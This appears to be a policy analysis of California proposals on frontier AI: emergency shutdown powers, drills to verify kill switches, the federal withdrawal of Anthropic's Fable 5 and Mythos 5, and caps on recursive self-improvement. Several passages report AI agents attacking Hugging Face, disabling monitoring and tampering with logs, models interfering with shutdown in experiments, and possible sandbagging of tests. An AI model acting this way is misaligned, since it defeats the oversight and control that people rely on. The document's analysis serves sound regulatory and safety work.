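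Other supporters included Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, and the Omidyar Network, which valued having the state set goals and accredited experts check whether AI systems meet them. They backed an earlier version, in which a seven-member commission would have written two levels of safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transportation and every other use of AI. Legislators removed the commission and gave a narrower job to the Government Operations Agency. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and approved the final one 37 to 0.

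In 2024, Anthropic expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought government and industry should experiment first. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties for models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compared the system to aviation regulation and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. His proposal would go well beyond SB 813 and AB 1405.

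The Chamber also objected that the July version did not make clear whether the commission's standards would go through California's normal rulemaking process, with public comment and a right to challenge the result in court. The final law avoids this objection only because it is voluntary. If a failed test could delay a model worth a billion dollars a year, companies would certainly want the right to go to court, and legislators would have to decide whether the model stays off the market during the appeal.

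## Emergency power to shut down a model

No California law on frontier AI lets a state official order a company to stop a model, even if an auditor finds it dangerous. According to the Governor of California, the agency's recommendations would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their own models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

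Legislators could adopt either part alone. But if no company had prepared to carry out a shutdown order, the state's power to issue one would be what *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, calls "a paper control."

### The state's order

The governor's summary describes the trigger only as "an emergency." Johnson adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, which would make it a last resort. The power would have done little in July, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, and so could not have refused to act before then.

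A shutdown power would be easier to apply if its trigger were something officials can observe, such as an agent still operating inside someone else's computers an hour after the company learned of it. Legislators might instead define an emergency by borrowing SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses a similar scale, dozens of deaths or billions of dollars, and compares it with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. That scale is sensible for planning disaster relief but a poor trigger for a shutdown, because officials would have to predict the size of a disaster while it was still small.

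The summary also does not specify who would decide on a shutdown. The Office of Emergency Services is a natural choice because it already receives the incident reports and runs a 24-hour warning center, though it would need technical staff. The attorney general would be a worse choice because he is suing OpenAI, and the company would suspect that any order from his office was meant to help the lawsuit.

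The governor's summary includes no time limit, appeal or penalty. If legislators reused SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, a company whose model brings in $1 billion a year would take in that much in about nine hours. A fine that grows with every hour the company delays the shutdown would work better.

Whoever decides whether to shut down a model will need to hear about the emergency in time. According to Johnson, the agency wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. Even with a 48-hour deadline, a company that noticed such an attack immediately could wait to report it until only about 12 hours remained.

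### SB 1047's "full shutdown"

Two years earlier, SB 1047 would have required developers to have shutdown capabilities in place before they started training, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill's text, as posted on the legislative site LegiPlex, said a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," which meant stopping the model's training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. This excluded weights that other people had downloaded, which the developer could not have shut down.

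The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to have a way to stop a customer's model. Developers would have had to describe in advance when they would shut a model down and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure, though the decision would have been theirs. The attorney general could have sued over a violation, but the bill gave no official the power to order an immediate stop.

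| | SB 1047 (2024) | Recommendations (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Company must be able to shut down its models | Yes, before training starts | Yes, with verified protocols |
| State can order a shutdown directly | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| Cloud companies have their own duty | Yes | Not specified |
| Effect on critical infrastructure | Developer must consider it | Not specified |

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to which models the bill covered and how little evidence supported it, but he did not criticize its shutdown clause. The 2025 report by the experts he then appointed does not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. The summer's incidents provided some of the evidence Newsom had wanted, and in September 2026 he asked the agency to study a kill switch.

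He also had a political reason. Johnson describes him as widely expected to run for president, and in Washington he presented the recommendations as an answer to Trump's approach. Still, the incidents would have given any governor good reason to reconsider. They show that developers can lose track of their agents and need a fast way to stop them, but offer less evidence that a developer would refuse to act once it knew of a problem. They therefore support the company's duty better than the state's power.

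### What a shutdown has to reach

A large developer runs the same model in many places, so one switch will rarely stop every copy. The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared for a shutdown.

| Where the model is | Who can stop it | How fast | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Developer or data center operator | Seconds to minutes | Yes, from the last saved version |
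| Internal agents | Developer | Seconds for the model, hours or days for what the agents left behind | They can restart the agents, but may not be able to repair the damage |
| Public service | Developer | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Copies at cloud partners | Cloud company, or the developer if it has the controls | Minutes to a day | Yes |
| Customers' deployments | Developer, or the customer if it holds a copy | Minutes if they depend on the developer's service, otherwise days | Usually, though customers may lose unfinished work |
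| Downloaded open weights | Each person with a copy | Never completely | Holders can restart their copies at any time |

A training run uses thousands of chips working in step under a scheduling program, and an engineer can cancel it with one command. If that fails, the data center operator can cut the power. The training program regularly saves a copy of the weights, so an abrupt stop destroys only the work since the last save. With 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each and a save every hour, the company would lose at most $100,000 of work, plus $2.4 million for each day the chips sat idle. The ASSURE Act would also allow an order to halt training. Such an order should forbid the company to resume the run elsewhere, because the saved copies would remain. In reinforcement learning, the model may also be running programs in practice environments, which the company must close separately.

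**Internal agents.** An agent works in a loop in which a program describes the situation to the model, the model replies with a command, and the program runs the command and sends back the result. Turning off the servers that run the model stops the agent from choosing its next step, but commands it has already started may keep running, passwords it stole still work, and the developer has no control over any software it planted on another company's machine. Engineers should therefore cut the agents' network access first, then stop the model, cancel the passwords and search for anything the agents left behind. They should copy the logs before erasing anything so that investigators have evidence to examine.

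For customers' convenience, the program may also be set to switch to a second model whenever the first is unavailable, so a runaway agent could continue with a weaker model after the shutdown. The company therefore has to stop the agents as well as the model.

Controls for internal agents have to run on separate accounts and machines, because agents at OpenAI were able to disable monitoring. Models have also interfered with shutdown instructions in some experiments, so the shutdown mechanism should not depend on the model's cooperation.

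Customers' requests to a developer's public service pass through a gateway, a set of servers that checks each account and sends the request to a copy of the model. The developer can reject all requests for one model at the gateway and leave its other models running. Deciding to do this and warning customers will probably take longer than the technical change.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centers. A developer may be unable to shut down the copies of its model running there by itself, so it needs either a way to shut them down remotely or a contract that requires the cloud company to do so at any hour. A state order addressed only to the developer would depend on that contract.

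Most customers' software reaches the model through the developer's online service and stops working when the developer shuts that service down. A few customers hold their own copy of the model, perhaps on a network with no outside connection, and have to turn it off themselves. If such a customer is a federal agency, California cannot make it do so.

**Open weights.** A site that hosts a model's weights can remove them in minutes, and cloud companies can stop running the model for their customers. Neither step affects copies on private machines. At one gigabit per second, someone can download 2 terabytes of weights in under four and a half hours, so the developer may have only a few hours to withdraw the weights before someone has a full copy.

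### Testing the switch

Newsom had asked about having a verification organization check the switch, but the November summary leaves out who would verify the protocols. Johnson reports that the agency wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. A verifier who wants to be invited back may hesitate to call a drill at an inconvenient hour, so the state should decide when drills happen.

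A verifier would begin with the company's list of every place the model runs, because even a perfect shutdown switch is no use against a copy that nobody remembered. Comparing the list with network traffic, cloud bills and the power use of the company's chips should reveal any missing copies.

The next step is a drill in which the company installs a small, harmless stand-in everywhere the real model runs, and the verifier orders a shutdown without warning. Timing starts when the order arrives, so the result includes the time it takes to find someone with the authority to act. Afterward, the verifier sends requests to every copy and checks whether any chip is still running the stand-in.

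The verifier should also make the drill harder. One version could disable the main control panel or assume that the engineer on duty is unreachable. Another could run a test agent in a sealed environment and instruct it to start background programs and copy itself to other machines. If the agent is still active after the drill, the company has found a weakness with little harm done.

The company could test a shutdown on the real service by turning off one region at a quiet hour while other regions serve that region's customers. It should then restore the region and time both the shutdown and the restoration, because a company that is unsure it can restart cleanly will hesitate to shut down.

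A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown mechanism is reliable. A mechanism that fails one time in ten still has about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of passing 20 independent drills in a row. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than one time in a hundred, a verifier would need 299 passes without a failure, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Nobody will shut down a major service 299 times, but a company can test the individual parts every day and run the full drill a few times a year.

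The switch will attract attackers, because anyone who gains control of it can take a service away from millions of people. At least two employees should have to approve its use, and the state should not hold a switch of its own. Having an official telephone the company and send a signed order takes a few minutes longer, but it prevents someone who breaks into a state computer from turning off every leading model in California.

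### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for almost three weeks. Both had been released on 9 June and used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

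According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It was told to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security without giving details. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not call for a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

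Anthropic disabled the models late that evening, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), so the whole process took less than seven hours. Customers could still use the company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people," all of whom had to switch to another model or do without.

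#### The legal basis

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Before this order, it had never used one to keep an American product from all foreigners.

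Export law is "a strained fit," according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Under the rules on "deemed exports," giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. But access to a model gives a user only the possibility of obtaining outputs that do not exist yet, and the department had taken the view that potential access is not a release. The department also could not easily have put the models on its list of controlled items, because the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

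#### The danger and the settlement

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerability, and all of them could produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. Based on the public evidence, the danger seems small compared with the disruption.

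The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required," according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic restored its own services the next day and promised to bring back access through the cloud companies as quickly as possible.

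By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government early access to important new models, dedicated research teams and significant computing power. Some of this extended work already under way, so these promises should not all be counted as concessions made to get the models back. But an order with no expiry date gives officials strong bargaining power, which they can use to ask for things that have little to do with the danger.

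Several observers doubted the government's motives. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company was to blame for the order because it had described its product "as a munition in every press release." Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system," with no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

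The case also shows why it isn't enough to require that a company first refuse to act. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. California officials in the same position could have claimed that the company was refusing to contain its model. The law would also need to set a standard of danger and require officials to show evidence that the model meets it.

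### Hospitals and businesses that depend on a model

Suppose a hospital uses one model to draft discharge notes and to warn nurses when a patient's test results suggest sepsis. If the model stops, doctors can type the notes themselves. Losing the warnings is more serious, particularly if the hospital has cut the staff who used to watch for signs of sepsis.

The state can avoid much of this harm by stopping only the dangerous part of the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models inside OpenAI, and shutting them down would not have affected the company's customers. If the danger came from a public model's ability to use the internet, the state could order that ability removed, and the hospital could still use the model to read test results. In other cases the developer could return customers to an older version, much as Anthropic's customers still had Opus 4.8 in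 June.

A full shutdown is sometimes the only option, for instance if someone is using a model to help release a pathogen and the company can't block the requests. The order will then harm some patients to protect other people, and officials should know roughly how many patients depend on the model before they sign it. Developers could keep a list of critical customers with an emergency contact for each. Hospitals should rehearse working without the model, as they already do for failures of their electronic records.

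A permanent exemption for hospitals would be a mistake because the company would have to keep the dangerous model running, and an attacker could try to gain access to it through a hospital's account.

### Political misuse and due process

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued against mandatory federal review of new models because a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. "Inevitably" is too strong, since regulators ground aircraft and recall food every year with little sign of political abuse. But the power to shut down a model is more tempting to abuse than most, because hundreds of millions of people use products from a few California companies to write, learn and discuss politics. A governor might be able to pressure a company just by hinting at a shutdown during a dispute over how its chatbot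 describes the governor.

Narrow grounds for a shutdown would help, and the law should rule out shutdowns over opinions in a model's output. It could require two officials to approve each order, including a technical expert whom the governor cannot dismiss at will. The officials could publish their reasons within a day, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Getting the second approval might delay a shutdown by an hour, which is acceptable in all but the fastest emergencies.

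Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but it objected in June that the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." A California shutdown order would also have to satisfy constitutional due process, which usually entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the state takes something from it. Courts make an exception for emergencies. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. Under that law, mine operators could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days.

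California has a similar procedure that state agencies can adopt. It lets an agency issue a temporary emergency decision when there is an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare. The agency must first hear from the affected party if practicable, even by telephone, and must begin a regular proceeding within ten days.

Ten days is a long time for a company that earns millions of dollars a day from a model. A better rule would limit the first order to 72 hours and put the burden of proof on the state to persuade a judge to extend it. The judge could appoint an independent expert to examine the logs in private. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its order by the evening of Monday, 15 June.

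Companies might also argue that a model's answers are speech, which the First Amendment makes very hard for a government to block in advance. Courts have not settled whether they are. An order to stop an agent from breaking into computers would be much easier to defend than an order to stop a chatbot from answering questions, which is another reason to define the emergency by what a model does.

### Servers outside California

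California would give a shutdown order to the company that controls the model, so the location of the chips matters less. A San Francisco company's model may run on chips in Texas, Virginia or Norway, but the company's engineers can stop those chips remotely, and a court can punish the company if it disobeys.

A shutdown order is weaker when someone other than the company controls the copy of the model. A cloud company that operates in California would probably cooperate, but a foreign host with no business in the state could ignore the order. The order would also cut off users in the other 49 states, which raises questions about interstate commerce. California could reduce this problem by limiting the order to the company's own laboratories when the danger is there, and by warning federal officials and other states before it shuts down a service open to the public.

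### Existing emergency law

Newsom already has broad emergency powers under the California Emergency Services Act. A governor can proclaim a state of emergency when a disaster, or extreme peril to people and property, is too much for any one local government to handle. The act's examples include fire, flood, epidemic and "cyberterrorism." After a proclamation, the governor can use the state's police power in the affected area and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay.

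A governor could try to use these powers against a model attacking California's hospitals or power grid. They would be harder to use against a model attacking a company in New York, or one that had escaped from a test but not yet hurt anyone. Disobeying an emergency order is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The act does not require companies to have a working shutdown switch.

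The attorney general can also ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can sometimes be obtained within a day. That would be fast enough for many disputes and would involve a court from the start, so legislators should make it the normal route whenever it is safe to wait that long. Officials would then reserve immediate orders for attacks already in progress, like the one on Hugging Face, where a day's delay would have covered more than a third of the time the agents were active.

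## A cap on AI that builds its own successor

The agency's remaining recommendation concerns AI models that design their own successors. It would give the state power to cap this process, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), and would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop AI. Companies already do the latter routinely, so much of the cap's effect would depend on how a law distinguishes it from RSI.

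### From coding help to a self-made successor

IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published a long report on automated AI research in August 2026. It splits the job into two abilities. One is software engineering, which here means writing the code that runs experiments and trains models. The other is research taste, or deciding which experiments are worth trying. As AI takes over more of both, a lab moves through roughly these stages:

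| Stage | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help | Writes pieces of code on request | Design, run and interpret every experiment |
| Delegated experiments | Writes most of the code, runs experiments and reports results | Choose the questions and check the answers |
| Automated research | Also chooses which experiments to run | Set goals and budgets, and approve each new model |
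| RSI | Designs, trains and tests its successor, which then does the same | Nothing that the process needs |

Everything above the last row is automated AI research, because people still direct it to some degree. Only the last row meets the definition in the governor's release, which requires that a model design its successor "without human input." An outsider might struggle to see a lab cross that line, because the same agents could still be writing the same sort of code, and the only change could be that nobody reads the plan before the training run starts.

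### How far the labs had got by late 2026

Anthropic published some of the most detailed figures on AI's role in building AI in *When AI builds itself*, a report issued on 4 June 2026. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said that Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems, up from a few percent before the coding tool Claude Code was released in early 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also producing about eight times as much code each quarter as a few years earlier. The company said that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had not arrived and was "not inevitable," though it might come soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats the report as arguably more important than the government's order against the company's models eight days later.

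Eight times as much code produces much less than eight times as much progress, because coding is only part of research. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a research project's time, and AI makes that part eight times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of its former time, so it goes about one and a half times as fast. Most of the remaining time goes to choosing questions, waiting for training runs and working out what the results mean.

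When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it said the model had helped with its own development. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes the company as saying that its team used early versions "to improve training and support the deployment of later versions." People were still in charge of that work, so it belongs with delegated experiments.

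There is less evidence on research taste. IFP describes an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, and progress on this problem could be scored, which is not true of many research questions. Anthropic has also reported that over eight months its models became much better at the loosely specified tasks its technical staff work on.

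Forecasts of when AI research and development will be fully automated differ by several years. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. Using trends like this in a simple model, METR estimates that AI will have automated over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have said 2028. These leaders know more about their own labs than METR does, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

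Whether automation has made the models themselves improve faster is a separate question, and in August the results conflicted. On Anthropic's benchmarks, its Mythos models followed a new, higher trend, while independent testing by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup.

IFP expects a sharp acceleration to become more likely as labs approach full automation, but it thinks progress might also only continue at its current rate. A shortage of data could hold models back. They might also keep improving at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messier work.

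### What the governor's release settles

Besides the definition quoted above, the Governor of California's release describes RSI as "AI that can develop more powerful versions of itself" and mentions companies' push to create new models "in a self-sustaining loop." A lab where agents do nearly all the research and a manager approves each training run falls outside the definition, because the manager has some input, but it arguably fits the looser phrase about more powerful versions.

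If legislators copied the definition into a statute, a company could avoid the cap by having an employee press a button. The recommendation offers a way around this because it would let the state cap the "development" of RSI as well as its use. Officials might then limit work that leads toward RSI before any model qualifies. That would cover a lot of ordinary automated research, though the release does not specify how much.

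The release describes the cap in fairly general terms. The state would have authority to impose a cap on "the most dangerous modes," and companies would have to be transparent about automated AI research as well as RSI. The release doesn't specify what unit the cap would use, how high it would be, whether it could be zero, who would set it, which companies it would bind or what would happen to a company that broke it. A legislature could decide some of these points in a statute and leave others to regulations.

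Disclosure is the easier half to carry out. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes a similar framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in building new models. As the arithmetic above shows, the share of code that AI writes would be a poor measure on its own. More informative measures would be the share of experiments that agents chose for themselves, the computing power those experiments used, and how often a person rejected an agent's plan.

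### What a cap could measure

Computing power is the obvious unit for a cap on recursive self-improvement, since chips are expensive and labs already track who uses them. An inspector can count chips and meter their electricity, but the reading is the same whether a chip is helping a customer write a letter or working out how to train the next model. The cap therefore depends on how the company labels its use of the chips.

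A limit based on human review comes closest to the governor's definition. The state could bar a company from starting to train a new model until named employees approve its design. But approval could become a formality. Suppose agents propose 2,000 changes a day to a lab's training code. Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each change can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so the lab must either let more than half through unread or rush the reviews. A better rule would require careful review of a few big decisions, such as what behavior the training rewards, and spot checks of the rest.

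The state could instead make a company wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. The dates would be easy to check, but the rule would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

A cap based on measured capability would come closest to addressing what people fear. Under IFP's version, government would act only after a lab's automated research crossed a threshold that careful analysis had linked to severe risk. It would then encourage the lab to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both approaches need tests that people trust, but a model can be tested only after it exists, and one that recognized the test might deliberately underperform.

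No single measure is good enough, which is a reason to combine them. For instance, capability tests could determine how long a waiting period should last.

### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced a bill that combines two of these measures. Bonta is sponsoring it with the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents the bill as a way to make safety keep pace with innovation. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes its limits as "speed limits."

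Focal News gives the fullest account. Leading developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would cap the share of computing power a company devotes to recursive self-improvement (RSI) and require the company to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

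These terms are specific to the bill. In its recommendation, the agency asks for authority to impose a cap without choosing a method. The bill also appears to use a broader definition of recursive self-improvement, which Focal News describes as AI systems building more capable successors, with no condition that humans be absent. On that reading, the bill would cover automated research that labs are already doing.

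**The waiting period.** This may turn out to be the more important limit. Suppose a lab needs 180 days to develop a model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by 30 percent. On paper, the lab finishes its tenth model after about 583 days. If it has to wait 60 days before using each model to build the next, it has finished only three by then. The wait adds a third to the first cycle and more than doubles the fifth, so it bites hardest if development really does run away. (A real lab could carry on with its older model in the meantime, which would soften the delay, and training runs take time however clever the researcher is.)

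Legislators would have to decide what counts as a new model. A lab saves many versions during one training run, and in reinforcement learning a model often produces the attempts that its next version learns from. If each saved version counted as a new model, the cap would stop this standard training method. A cap that covered only finished products would miss what OpenAI did with early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex. A sensible rule might apply when a lab first lets a version write training code or choose experiments for a different model.

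The restriction on "internal" use could leave another gap. A lab might have to wait two months after releasing a model to use it for its own research, while any customer could use it to build a competing model from the day of release. The final text could address this by limiting such use in the developer's terms of service.

**The quarterly adjustment.** The cap must be revisable because a fixed number in a statute would soon be wrong. But California's normal rulemaking would take up almost the whole quarter, with up to 30 working days of legal review on top of the public comment period. Legislators would need to create a faster procedure or write a formula into the bill. The Office of Emergency Services would also need people who understand training runs, and companies with a great deal of money at stake could challenge its changes in court.

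Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he didn't name them. Limiting it to five spares small companies and keeps the evaluators' job manageable, but it requires the state to rank labs. If the state ranked them by their released models, a company could escape the bill by keeping its best model private and staying in sixth place. A bill about internal research should discourage that kind of secrecy. A threshold based on computing power used for research would be harder to evade, and it would let the number of covered labs change.

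Becker also said that the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out. Monthly verification at five companies means 60 reviews a year, and very few people do this work professionally.

### A compute-share cap, worked through

A hypothetical lab has 1 million chips. It uses 500,000 to serve customers and 250,000 to train its next flagship model. AI agents use 100,000 to run experiments on better training methods. The current model uses another 60,000 to produce training data for its successor by writing problems, solving them and grading the solutions. Staff use 60,000 for experiments they design themselves, and the last 30,000 go to safety research.

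Focal News gives no figure for the cap, so suppose it is 15 percent. The lab reports only the agents' experiments as RSI, which puts it at 10 percent, within the cap. An evaluator then points out that a model in the data project is helping to build a more capable successor, and reclassifies the project as RSI. This puts the lab over the limit, even though it hasn't changed how it uses its chips.

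| What counts as RSI | Chips | Share of all 1 million chips | Share of the 500,000 not serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' experiments | 100,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Also the AI-written training data | 160,000 | 16% | 32% |
| Also the flagship training run, if agents designed it | 410,000 | 41% | 82% |

The right-hand column matters as much as the choice of projects. If the law measured the share of research chips only, the lab would exceed 15 percent even on the narrowest count. If it measured the share of all chips, the lab could add 67,000 chips to serve more customers, which would bring 160,000 down to just under 15 percent of the total without changing the research.

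A percentage cap allows a bigger lab more self-improvement. At 15 percent, a lab with 1 million chips could use 150,000 and a rival with 200,000 could use 30,000, even though the risk presumably depends on the total amount of research the agents do. An absolute limit would avoid that problem, but it would loosen in practice as chips and training methods improved. If legislators keep the percentage, they should base it on research computing only and also set an absolute ceiling.

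A lab's researchers can also send their agents' requests through the public service, and the accounts may then show the chips that handle those requests as serving customers. The definition should depend on the purpose of the work, regardless of which server runs it.

### The moratorium announced the same day

KTVU reported that lawmakers on 7 December introduced a package to establish "a temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence," along with safety standards, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. Its summary does not specify the moratorium's length, the conditions for lifting it or the bill that contains it.

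The moratorium might be another name for the waiting period in Becker's bill, which temporarily halts each new model, or it might be a separate ban on the whole activity until the state has rules in place. It could also refer to the ASSURE Act, but AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes only a power to stop training in an emergency, and a moratorium would apply even without an emergency. The distinction has large consequences because Becker's percentage cap would have no effect during a general ban.

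A separate federal proposal, whose name is very similar to that of Becker's bill, adds to the confusion. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) described the Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna of California planned to introduce in Congress. The act would impose a full moratorium on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

### The case for a cap

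The main argument for a cap is that outside testers and defenders need time to keep up with new models. If testers need two months to examine a model and the lab produces a new one every month, the lab will be two generations ahead by the time they finish their report. IFP points to the jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and considers what would happen if jumps of that size came every week or even every day. Companies would have to patch their software against each one before the next arrived.

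Faults could also pass from one model to the next. An agent that writes the training code for its successor could weaken the safety training or plant something in the lab's systems, by mistake or on purpose, and people might find the change hard to notice and hard to undo. This risk is speculative, but less so since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

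A third danger would exist even if every model behaved perfectly. A lab whose internal models were many generations ahead of anything the public could use would have an enormous advantage in business and in cyber operations. A limit on internal research would keep the gap between internal and public models smaller.

Labs are unlikely to slow down one at a time, because each expects the others to carry on. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, have suggested they would support managing the pace. Support from companies that would have to obey the rule carries some weight, though a rule that restrains every company can also help the leader keep its lead. IFP notes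 that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims.

The state also has a reason to create the power before it is sure it needs it. IFP worries that a frightened public would otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers, which would stop useful AI as well as dangerous AI. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* likewise says the threat from automated research is time-sensitive enough that Congress should act decisively.

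### Objections and replies

**There is no agreed definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI).** Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* called it "an active deployment priority at frontier AI companies" in March 2026, and Anthropic said in June that it had not arrived. Both can be right, because the Stanford paper uses the term for work that the governor would presumably call automated AI research. A company facing a cap is entitled to know which meaning applies. The best solution is for the operative part of the law to avoid the term and list activities instead, such as letting agents choose training experiments, using a model to write or grade its successor's training data, and letting agents change training code without review. An agency could update the list. Companies would still argue over borderline projects, as they do over tax deductions for research, but they would be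 arguing about specific activities.

IFP recommends that government and industry prototype verification technology and build a fully verifiable data center, so the state should not expect a perfect way to verify compliance by next year. In the meantime, sampling would catch many violations. A lab's scheduling software records every job it runs, and evaluators could pick 100 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, and read the code behind them. If the lab has mislabeled 5 percent of its computing power, they have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one case. If it has mislabeled 1 percent, the chance is 63 percent, which is still a serious legal risk for the company. Sampling works only if the records are genuine, and the agents in July tried to tamper with logs, so evaluators should compare the records with electricity use.

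**The work would move elsewhere.** If the law applied to a company's total computing power wherever it was, a lab would gain little by moving chips out of California. It could evade the cap more effectively by hiring an uncovered firm in another state to run the agents and send back the results. Legislators could count work that a contractor or affiliate does for a covered lab, as SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue. They cannot easily stop founders from starting the next lab in Texas. Existing labs would have to relocate thousands of employees who are hard to replace, so a mild cap probably wouldn't drive them out, but a severe one might.

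**China would catch up.** I find no way for California to answer this alone.

The employees' letter asked for an international effort, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while leaving today's safe applications available. A state can't sign a treaty, and a cap that bound only American labs would give their Chinese rivals time to catch up. How much time would depend on the level of the cap. Slowing a lab by 10 percent for a year would set it back about five weeks, which may be tolerable, but a long moratorium could erase its entire lead. Moving fast can also help rivals, because those that copy or steal from the leading lab gain from whatever it builds. IFP wants Washington to tighten chip controls and protect model weights,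 so that American labs have time to be careful, and to use its dialogue with China to prepare joint guidelines. Those steps are outside California's control, but they would make a state cap much easier to defend.

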